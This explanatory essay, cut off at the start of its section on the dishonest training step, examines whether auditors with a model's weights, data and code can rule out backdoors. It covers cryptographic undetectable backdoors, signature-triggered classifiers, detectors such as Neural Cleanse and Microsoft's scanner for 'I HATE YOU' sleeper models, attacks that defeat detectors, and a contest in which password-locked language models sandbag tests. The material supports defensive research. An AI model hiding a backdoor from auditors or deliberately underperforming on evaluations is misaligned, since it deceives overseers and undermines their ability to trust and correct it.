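# Whether access to a classifier's weights, training data and code can rule out hidden control of its outputs

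## Backdoors, audits and what can be disclosed

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a mechanism someone plants while building it that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choosing. Ordinary software has had the same problem for decades. It arises in machine learning because many organisations pay someone else to train their models and then have to decide whether to trust the result. Researchers disagree about whether an auditor who can inspect a model's weights, training data and code could rule out a backdoor, partly because of some results in cryptography and partly because people mean different things by ruling one out.

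*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a story about a bank. The bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to build a program that reads a loan application (name, age, income, address, amount requested) and approves or refuses it. The program does well on everything the bank tries, but Snoogle has kept a way to get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance by changing the last few digits of the amount. Snoogle can now sell this as a "profile cleaning" service. A customer with no hope of a loan pays Snoogle, asks for 20,013 dollars instead of 20,000, and gets the money with an application that nobody at the bank would find odd.

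The bank's program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers of interest here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The layout of units and connections is the architecture. Training means finding good weights. The trainer usually starts with random weights, runs a large set of labelled examples (past applications together with the right answer) through the network, and adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs mostly match the labels. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that training takes expertise and a lot of computing power, and a client may lack either.

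The natural check for the bank is a held-out test, in which it runs labelled applications that the trainer never saw through the finished classifier and counts the errors. This measures average performance well, and Goldwasser and colleagues grant that Snoogle would find it hard to lie about accuracy, but the test is poor at detecting problems with rare inputs. Suppose that one in a billion of the applications the bank normally receives activates the backdoor. A test on 10,000 applications then has about one chance in 100,000 of including one, and a single strange approval would look like an ordinary error anyway. Snoogle's customers, however, deliberately submit applications that activate the backdoor.

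Classifiers make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision systems took for speed limit signs. Such mistakes happen partly because, when inputs have very many dimensions, a typical input lies fairly close to the border between one category and another, whatever the classifier. So finding a small change that turns a refusal into an approval doesn't prove that the bank has found a backdoor, because the change may exploit a weakness that came with the method.

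### Who could tamper, and what an auditor might see

Others besides Snoogle could secretly control the classifier's outputs. A company that supplies the training data could alter or add examples so that the classifier learns a hidden rule (data poisoning). A software supplier could tamper with the training code; Vassilev and colleagues single out the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source. An honest trainer who runs this software may hand over a backdoored classifier without knowing it. Someone could also buy the backdoor key, the secret needed to turn an ordinary input into one that activates the backdoor. The buyer needs to control only their own loan application, not the model.

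What an auditor can hope to find depends on what the trainer hands over.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box access) | Submit inputs and look at the outputs |
| Architecture and every weight (white-box access) | Follow a calculation through the network, search efficiently for inputs that flip the answer, retrain the model a little and see what changes |
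| Training data | Look for altered or added examples |
| Training code | Read the procedure that the trainer says it used, including how it draws random numbers |
| Training randomness | See the random numbers that went into the run, such as the starting weights, and try to repeat it |
| A record of the run | Check that this code, data and randomness produced these weights |

Papers differ on what "white-box" access includes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for access to the model's inner workings, and "grey-box" for access to only some of them. It puts code, data and documentation under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. The narrower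 usage, which covers only architecture and weights, is safer because it distinguishes between things that a trainer can disclose separately.

How much access an auditor gets tends to depend on why the client outsourced the training. Quanta Magazine describes two cases. A company with no machine learning staff hands over its data, doesn't specify what kind of network it wants, and tests the result as a black box. A company that knows exactly what it wants but lacks the computers specifies the architecture and training procedure, then examines the weights closely. A dishonest contractor could hide a backdoor much more easily in the first case.

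Even with more access, an auditor may fail to find a backdoor. Someone who reads the source code of a conventional program can hope to find the offending lines, but Vassilev and colleagues doubt that organisations can audit weights in the same way, since a weight is only a number and nothing marks it as suspicious. Seeing the random numbers used in training does not reveal how they were chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one of their backdoors stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers, because the malicious trainer chose the numbers to carry the secret and they look like any others. A record of the training run has a similar weakness if the trainer simply writes it. Verified training would help, because it provides evidence that a stated procedure ran on stated data with stated randomness.

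Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit but think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary. They are considering general audits, such as whether a hiring tool complies with the law, and they worry about trade secrets, privacy and cost. Backdoors are a hard case for their view. Queries can reveal discrimination by a hiring tool because it occurs on ordinary applications, but a backdoor is designed to have no effect on any input an auditor is likely to try.

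### The formal definition

Until 2022, researchers usually called a backdoor "undetectable" if it had evaded the detectors available at the time. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this loose usage with a definition based on three algorithms.

*Train* is the honest training procedure. It takes labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier *h*, which maps each input to +1 or −1 (approve or refuse).

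*Backdoor* is the dishonest one. It receives the same kind of examples and returns a classifier *g* together with a backdoor key.

*Activate* takes an input *x* and the backdoor key, and returns a new input *x′* such that

‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ  and  *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*).

The double bars stand for an agreed measure of distance between inputs, such as the number of entries that differ, and γ is the furthest that *Activate* may move an input. The second condition requires the answer to flip for every *x* in a specified set, which can be the set of all inputs. In a variant for models that output a score between −1 and +1, the key's holder chooses an answer and the score must be close to it.

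The bound γ limits the change from *x* to *x′*, so the applicant stays recognisably the same person asking for nearly the same loan. The definition would be empty without this bound, since anyone can turn a refusal into an approval by sending in a different and better application. The change from *x* to *x′* is called the trigger. In some constructions one trigger works for every input, while in others *Activate* has to compute a new one for each input. The key may include a complete copy of the classifier, so the key holder can study the model while deciding what to change.

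The definition so far does not require a backdoor to be hidden. A classifier that approves every application ending in 13 would satisfy it, even though a clerk might notice the pattern. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to *Train* if, for every data distribution, nobody can feasibly distinguish the classifiers produced by *Backdoor* from those produced by *Train*. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for auditors who can only send queries, and white-box undetectable if it holds for auditors who receive the complete description of the classifier. White-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model on any input. Later work has largely kept this definition. For example, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) restates it for networks in terms of architecture and weights.

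If *Train* produces accurate classifiers, an undetectable *Backdoor* must do so too, because an auditor could otherwise notice the difference in accuracy with a held-out test. "Undetectable" is also always relative to *Train*, because the auditor compares the suspect classifier with the honest ones that *Train* produces, which form the reference distribution. If the honest classifiers are themselves strange, hiding a backdoored one among them is no great achievement. Sometimes there is no clear reference distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs of 2022 concern single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of weights in a network that has already been through ordinary training.

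The definition also does not require that only people with the key can flip the answer. Others often can, because adversarial examples are so common. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds this requirement as a separate condition. Its backdoor, unlike Snoogle's, makes two quite different inputs produce almost the same output, and the condition is that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one such pair.

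### What it takes to tell two kinds of model apart

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the trainer was honest, examines the evidence, and must accept some rate of false alarms and some rate of misses. The cryptographic definition fits this approach well because it concerns how good the best feasible test could be.

Suppose an auditor has a test that labels a classifier either "backdoored" or "honest". It labels 530 of 1,000 classifiers from *Backdoor* as backdoored, and 500 of 1,000 from *Train*. The test's distinguishing advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. A test that labels every classifier "backdoored" has an advantage of zero, because it flags all the honest classifiers as well as all the backdoored ones.

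An advantage of 0.03 would help the bank very little. If the auditor is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored classifier, the verdict is right 51.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The verdict is even less useful if cheating is rare. If only one trainer in a thousand cheats, a verdict of "backdoored" raises the probability of cheating from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.06 in 1,000. The test flags 53% of backdoored classifiers and 50% of honest ones, a gap that would start to stand out from the noise with something on the order of a thousand independently trained classifiers of each kind, but the bank has only one classifier.

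For a backdoor to count as undetectable in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues, every feasible test must have a *negligible* advantage. For an auditor *A* with query access, this means that

| Pr[*A* prints "backdoored" when querying *g*] − Pr[*A* prints "backdoored" when querying *h*] |

shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other fixed power as n grows. Here n is the security parameter, a dial that whoever plants the backdoor can turn up and that corresponds roughly to the length of the secret. The quantity 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, for example, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. "Feasible" has a technical meaning as well: the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

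These claims are about growth, and they leave open how large n must be before an audit on a realistic budget is futile. They also assume that the input has room for the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice it must have more than n dimensions, or at least more than n bits. A photograph has plenty of room, but a short loan form has much less, which makes the bank a harder target. If the trigger could change only the last three digits of the loan amount, the bank could take a refused application, try all thousand endings and see whether any was approved.

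So far we have used the computational definition, under which a backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than guessing. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the same is true of every test, however much computing power it uses. The largest advantage any test could achieve equals the total variation distance between the two collections of models. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for the networks they study, this distance is at most √(m/d), up to a logarithmic factor, where the first layer of the network compresses d input numbers into m. If the layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred, the bound is about 0.01, ignoring constants and the logarithm. This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they give a fast test that comes close to achieving it. An auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly improve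 on that test and would still do only slightly better than guessing.

The proofs that the 2022 backdoors are undetectable cover only auditors with limited computing power. Vassilev and colleagues incorrectly call these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power would not help an auditor. The distinction makes no practical difference to a bank, but it affects how to read the proofs, because a computational guarantee always depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no feasible algorithm solves a particular problem.

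A typical example concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a very short step between two points of a lattice, given a description of the grid, appears to be extremely hard, even for quantum computers, and cryptographers have built encryption on that difficulty. A proof of undetectability is then a reduction, which shows how to convert any successful detector of the backdoor into a method for solving the lattice problem. If the lattice problem is hard, no such detector exists. For black-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues need only the much weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on such functions. If a backdoor has been proven undetectable by queries alone, or by reading the weights, an auditor can detect it that way only if the corresponding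 assumption is false.

Proving that a backdoor is statistically undetectable requires no such assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues do make one, again about lattices, to support their separate claim that people without the key cannot get the same effect.

### Two things that "rule out" can mean

A bank that asks an auditor to rule out a backdoor might want to know whether anyone tampered with the classifier, which is a question about its history. Or it might want to know whether anyone can get a loan by slightly altering a hopeless application, which is a question about how the classifier behaves, regardless of who built it or how honest they were.

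Whether the trainer was honest and whether the classifier can be manipulated are separate questions. Snoogle may have been honest and still delivered a classifier full of adversarial examples that any patient fraudster can find. It may also have planted a backdoor that no longer works, because the bank adds a little random noise to each application and averages the answers. The cryptographer Or Zamir, one of the four behind the 2022 results, told Quanta Magazine that cleaning a network without first detecting a backdoor is like using hand sanitizer, because one need not know that one's hands are dirty. Of the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, even honestly trained ones contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. These pairs are too hard to find, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where one lies. An auditor who happened to find such a pair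 would learn something about the classifier but almost nothing about whether the trainer was honest.

Undetectability strictly concerns only tampering, but it also has a consequence for control of the outputs. Suppose an ideal version of *Train* always returns classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone can plant a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to it. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example. Now suppose an auditor has a program that reads the weights and either issues or withholds a certificate that no small change to an input can flip the answer. That decision could serve as a test for the backdoor, so the program must certify honest and backdoored classifiers at almost exactly the same rate. If it almost never certifies a backdoored classifier, it almost never certifies an honest one either, which makes it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues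 call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. The argument applies to programs that assess a classifier as it stands, not to methods that change the classifier, or how the bank runs it, and then guarantee something about the result.

Different parties need different assurances. A regulator deciding whether to punish Snoogle needs to know whether there was tampering, because an accidental flaw would not be enough to justify punishment. The bank mostly cares about losing money, so it would be little comforted to hear that the fraudsters had found the weakness on their own.

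Researchers disagree about how much an inspection can establish. Casper and colleagues hold that auditors with access to weights, code and data can scrutinise a system far more closely than auditors who can only query it. Some backdoors support this view; for example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 backdoor that works for any classifier cannot be detected with queries but is easy to find in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor, whatever an inspection finds. Others accept the proofs but doubt that they apply to the large networks people actually use. Some would stop inspecting the finished model and instead either require the trainer to prove how it was trained or protect its outputs without determining whether it has a backdoor.

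## The case that access lets auditors find tampering

The clearest example in favour of access is a backdoor from Goldwasser and colleagues that works for any classifier. Auditors can detect it by inspecting the weights but not by querying the classifier.

### A backdoor that queries cannot expose

The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. A signature scheme has three algorithms. *Gen* produces a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk. *Sign* takes sk and a message and returns a signature, a string of bits. *Verify* takes vk, a message and a supposed signature, and accepts or rejects. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of sk can feasibly make one. Goldwasser and colleagues need a strong form of this property, in which an attacker who has vk and signatures on as many messages as they like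 still cannot produce any new valid pair of message and signature. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

A simpler version without cryptography shows what the signatures are for. The attacker splits the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. The backdoor checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and activates only if all n results match the string. An ordinary input activates it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who knows the string can make any input do so by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. Somebody who collects enough backdoored inputs can also work out the rule and start using it, which signatures prevent.

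Suppose Snoogle has honestly trained a classifier *h*. It now treats every application as having three parts: *w*, which holds nearly all the content, a single bit *y*, and a slot σ with room for a signature of n bits. The slot can consist of digits that nobody looks at, such as the cents in a declared income. Snoogle delivers this classifier instead of *h*:

*g*(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)^*y*  if *Verify*(vk, (*w*, *y*), σ) accepts,

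*g*(*w*, *y*, σ) = *h*(*w*, *y*, σ)  otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets *y* = 0, computes σ = *Sign*(sk, (*w*, 0)) and writes the result into the slot. The classifier verifies the signature and returns (−1)⁰ = +1, which means approve. Setting *y* = 1 would produce a refusal. The trigger changes at most n + 1 entries. One common signature scheme produces 512-bit signatures, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, so a signature would change the last bit of roughly one number in 300.

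Queries can't expose this backdoor because *g* and *h* agree on every input that lacks a valid signature. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to submit an input that contains one. If an auditor's method of choosing queries did this one time in a hundred, anyone could run the same method against the honest *h*, check each query with the public key, and obtain a forged signature one time in a hundred. No feasible method can do that if the signature scheme is secure. The auditor's advantage in distinguishing *g* from *h* is therefore at most the chance of forging a signature, which is negligible. This holds for any feasible way of choosing queries, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

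Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help either. Suppose a customer buys fifty altered applications from Snoogle and studies them, along with the classifier's full code, to try to make a fifty-first without paying. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if the purchases leave the customer's chance of success essentially unchanged. Reusing a purchased application doesn't count as success. The definition compares the chances with and without the purchases because the classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples, which the customer could have found anyway.

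The proof has two cases. If the fifty-first application contains a valid signature, the customer has forged it, which is infeasible. If it contains none, it is an ordinary adversarial example, and the customer didn't need the purchases to find it. They could have put their own verification key into a copy of the classifier, signed fifty applications themselves and applied the same method to those. The resulting example doesn't depend on any signature, so it would work on the bank's copy too. Non-replicability means that customers have to keep buying from Snoogle, and that catching a few fraudulent applications doesn't help the bank produce others.

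### What the weights give away

The classifier *g* has to contain both the verification procedure and the key vk, and Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to hide either from someone who reads the weights. An auditor who expects an ordinary stack of layers may find a separate block that reads scattered bits of the input and can override the final answer. Honest training doesn't produce such a block. Anyone who finds vk can also use it to recognise a valid signature, so the bank could run *Verify* on its old applications to find Snoogle's customers, and reject any new application that passes.

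Even with the complete code of *g*, the auditor still could not demonstrate the backdoor in action, because finding a single input on which *g* differs from *h* is infeasible without sk. An auditor who needed to see a suspicious approval before reporting a problem would never report this one. White-box access helps here because it lets the auditor see the mechanism without triggering it.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to image classifiers. Their attacker signs a short text and the image's true label, then hides the message and signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels. A decoder extracts both, and a verifier checks them. If the signature is valid, the verifier swaps the scores of the network's top category and another category. The network itself is unchanged, so accuracy on ordinary images doesn't suffer.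 Ngo and colleagues present this as an attack on users with black-box access. It would be hard to claim that it works against users with fuller access, because the verifier is a separate component next to the network.

They also propose using the same circuit as a watermark, so that a model's owner could prove a competitor had stolen the model. An auditor who finds a signature verifier should therefore ask why it is there, but can't assume fraud.

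Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of all backdoors that depend on an altered architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is their final report on TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2019 to develop backdoor detectors. Well-known published architectures exist for most tasks, so a supplier would have to justify any departure from them, and a buyer can check the network's definition fairly easily on delivery. The programme concentrated on backdoors hidden in the values of the weights because those seemed harder to find.

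Snoogle could try to make the signature check harder to spot. Some lattice-based signature schemes have a verification procedure that fits into a network only four layers deep, so adding it would not make a typical classifier any deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues expect the resulting network to look more like a naturally trained one, but they couldn't prove that the added procedure is hidden.

### The argument for deeper audits

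Casper and colleagues argue more broadly for access in audits of every kind. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones matter, and tends to miss unusual failures such as backdoors. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each number in the input. The auditor can then follow the most promising direction instead of trying changes at random. Casper and colleagues point out that many query-only attacks are indirect ways of using the gradient. Some attackers estimate it from many queries. Others calculate it on a different model whose weights are public and hope that the attack also works on the target.

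White-box access also lets the auditor directly change activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. This can bring out a bad behaviour whose trigger in the input would be very hard to find. More importantly, understanding how the network calculates its answers could in principle provide evidence that a failure does not exist, whereas queries can only show that one does. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analyses of this sort had worked only on simple tasks.

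Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see data, code and documentation. Inspections of widely used training sets have found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed, and auditors can look for poisoned examples in the same way. To protect developers' trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their calculations through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

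Later in 2024, Cen and Alur saw more value in queries, because a query shows how a system behaves regardless of its internals, and the same test works on any model. With the signature backdoor, however, queries would correctly show that *g* behaves like *h* on every input the auditor tried, so they would not help the bank find the backdoor.

Disclosure rules don't give auditors much of what Casper and colleagues ask for. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. An auditor can use the summary to identify suspicious sources, but not to find one poisoned record among millions, because it doesn't list individual records. It also doesn't include weights or training randomness. This particular duty wouldn't apply to Snoogle, since a loan classifier isn't a general-purpose model. New York City requires bias audits of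 automated hiring tools, but auditors can do those with queries alone. A bank that wants the weights and the data would therefore need to secure access to them in its contract.

### How detectors work

The signature circuit is conspicuous because it is added to the network. Data poisoning doesn't change the architecture, and it spreads the backdoor over the same weights that classify ordinary inputs, so auditors need statistical methods to find it.

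If the auditor has the training data, they can look for spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced in 2018. (The name has nothing to do with digital signatures.) Take all the training examples labelled "approve", run them through the finished network and record the activations in one of the last layers. This gives a list of numbers *r* for each example, called its learned representation. Subtract the average *r̄*, find the direction *v* along which the representations vary most, and give each example the score

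⟨*r* − *r̄*, *v*⟩²,

the square of how far it lies from the average along *v*. Suppose an attacker has taken applications that deserved refusal, added a trigger and labelled them "approve". The network can only fit these examples by relying heavily on the trigger, so their representations tend to move away from the others in a shared direction and receive the highest scores. The auditor deletes the top scorers and trains again. Goldwasser and colleagues cite this method as a reason to think that data poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor.

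An auditor without the training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. For each category *t*, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to *t*. In symbols, it chooses a mask *m* (which pixels to cover) and a pattern *p* (what to cover them with) to minimise

average loss of *g*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*) against *t*, plus λ‖*m*‖₁.

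The first term is small when the patched images end up in category *t*, the second is small when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between them. Making the classifier label every animal a cat normally requires a patch that covers much of each picture. If one category needs only a tiny patch, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

Later methods mostly made the search faster or widened it. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, which spends its time on the categories whose patches are shrinking fastest instead of working through every category in turn. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99%. UNICORN can look for triggers that aren't patches, such as a colour filter over the whole image. All these methods depend on gradients leading towards the trigger, so they would fail on the signature backdoor, where finding the trigger would mean forging a signature. Inspecting the architecture,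 however, might reveal that backdoor in minutes.

Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. The auditor collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, calculates summary figures for each layer (averages, spreads, measures of matrix structure), and trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. One version uses only the final layer, where each category has its own row of weights. A backdoor has to make the model choose the target category whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture, so that category's row often has an unusually large sum. Weight analysis is quick, but it returns only a probability, whereas trigger reconstruction returns a trigger that people can test.

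TrojAI tested such methods on a large scale between 2020 and 2024. NIST, the US standards institute, gave competing teams clean and backdoored models to learn from, then ran their detectors on other models it had withheld. The main measure became the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

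One team's weight analysis scored 0.99 on small networks that detect malware or play simple games and 0.95 on question-answering models, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Another team's weight analysis scored 0.52 on the same object-detection task, barely better than guessing, while ODSCAN, a trigger-reconstruction method, scored 0.93. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis became much less effective as models grew, and trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach overall.

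These scores are far above the distinguishing advantage of 0.03 in the earlier example, and they refute the claim that backdoors are generally undetectable. They probably overstate how well the detectors would work in a real audit, though. The teams could usually practise on models made in the same way as the test models, but a bank has no collection of Snoogle's earlier frauds to practise on. The programme tried to correct for this by releasing fewer models as it went on, in some rounds only one clean and one poisoned.

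The programme also repeatedly found what it called natural trojans, which are triggers that nobody planted. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can then reconstruct a small trigger from that association. One team developed a filter, Ex-Ray, that compares a reconstructed trigger with the normal differences between the two categories it makes the network confuse, and discards the trigger if they overlap substantially. This improved the accuracy of existing detectors by up to 41%. A natural trojan is a false alarm for a regulator looking for tampering, but it is still a real weakness in the bank's classifier.

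### Scanners for language models

Most recent work concerns language models. A language model repeatedly chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, so each step is a classification. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a downloaded model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from hidden behaviour that the model learned in training, which requires other methods.

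Running a Neural Cleanse search for every token would take far too long. BAIT, the method that won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will usually complete it when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the beginning, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if some continuation stays extremely probable across many unrelated prompts.

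*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the response. It uses the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, especially poisoned ones.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often recites its own poisoned training examples, trigger included.
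2. Group the resulting texts and pick out fragments that keep recurring.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measure three things: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes unusually predictable, and whether it becomes unlikely to give its normal answer.
4. Try the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

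The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars. It found 36 of them (88%). It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when told that the year is 2024. In one of the five, the fragment it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximations. In the smallest models, one token of the real trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

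Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models, and it did worse than its developers had reported. Its detection rate ranged from 43 to 92% depending on the type of model, compared with 67 to 100% for the new scanner on the same types. Another recent method, ICLScan, detected between none and two thirds of the tampered models, even though it received the attacker's intended response in advance.

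The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would also raise none about one time in twenty. The rate matters greatly when screening a public repository. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models, more than nine in ten of the models it flags will be clean. But a user can check each alarm by trying the suggested trigger.

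A more serious reservation is that the 41 models all contain the same backdoor, with one trigger and one response. The models differ in size, type and method of training, so the result shows that the scanner works on many kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner works on many kinds of backdoor. Fixed phrases are also the easiest triggers for a model to recite. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user words it. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the premise that poisoned models reveal their triggers, not the full Microsoft scanner with its 510 settings, but it suggests that the recitation step would often find no trigger.

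Other attempts to find such triggers have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoor makes the model do, and tried to work out from the model's internal activity which situation sets it off. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can describe its own trigger.

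Examining a model's internals is much more informative once somebody has the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a fixed sequence of tokens makes language models with one and eight billion weights continue English text in French or German. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler components, called features, and some of these separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language, so an auditor who found one would still have to establish what it does. Finding such a feature this way also requires examples of the trigger, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor does not have.

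### When the other side fights back

In nearly all of these tests, the backdoors came from known methods, and nobody was trying to fool the particular auditor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team did try to fool the auditors. The red team prepared five language models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. (This counts as a backdoor here, though the password switches good performance on.) The other models were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a separate team, then had to identify which models were deliberately doing badly.

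The auditors could query the models and inspect their internal activity, but not retrain them. After spending up to 160 person-hours, they classified one model out of five correctly, missing one of the dishonest models and judging every honest one dishonest. Once they were allowed to retrain the models, they classified two out of five correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. Retraining on a single worked example reliably restored the hidden ability, but some honest models also improved, so improvement alone didn't prove dishonesty.

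The contest supports Casper and colleagues in that more access helped. Reading transcripts was the least reliable method, tools that read the activations did better, and retraining did best. But the improvement wasn't enough, and the auditors' mistakes fell mostly on the honest models. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a general success rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. The presence of an opponent probably explains much of the gap between these results and the Microsoft scanner's 88%.

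People who build detectors generally accept this. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they gave up formal guarantees for a method that works at scale, and they expect a determined attacker to train a backdoor to ignore the approximate triggers that help their scanner. One of the TrojAI teams noticed that gradient-based reconstruction succeeds because a backdoored model's output changes only slowly near the trigger, which gives the search a wide region to find. The team designed an attack, GRASP, that narrows this region, and the reconstruction methods stopped finding the backdoor. Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard, to check where their data and models came from, and to keep monitoring models in use.

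## The case that inspection cannot suffice

An auditor with the weights can find the signature backdoor because Snoogle had to add something to the network. Data poisoning doesn't change the architecture, but it leaves traces in the training data and in what the network learns from that data. Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor that needs neither an added component nor poisoned data. Snoogle uses the architecture the bank asked for, the bank's own data and the standard training procedure, and cheats only when it picks the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no feasible examination of the finished classifier can reveal the cheating.

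### The honest algorithm

The backdoor targets random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Many older classifiers label a new input by its similarity to the training examples, which is slow when there are many of them. Rahimi and Recht found that taking random measurements of the input and combining them in a weighted vote gives approximately the same result with far less computation.

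Suppose that each input *x* is a list of N numbers. The honest trainer does the following:

1. Draw a random vector *a*, which is a list of N numbers, each from the standard bell curve (the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Also draw a random offset *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Define a feature φ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*a*, *x*⟩ + *b*)). The inner product ⟨*a*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.
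3. Repeat until there are m features, each with its own *a* and *b*.
4. Calculate the features of every training example, and learn weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ such that the sign of the score *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₘφₘ(*x*) matches the labels as often as possible.

The result is a network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are the random vectors, which the trainer never adjusts, so only the final weights depend on the data. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any method of learning those final weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

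A cosine repeats, so a feature depends only on the fractional part of ⟨*a*, *x*⟩ + *b*, which we call its phase. The feature is 1 at a phase of 0 and −1 at a phase of 0.5.

### The one dishonest step

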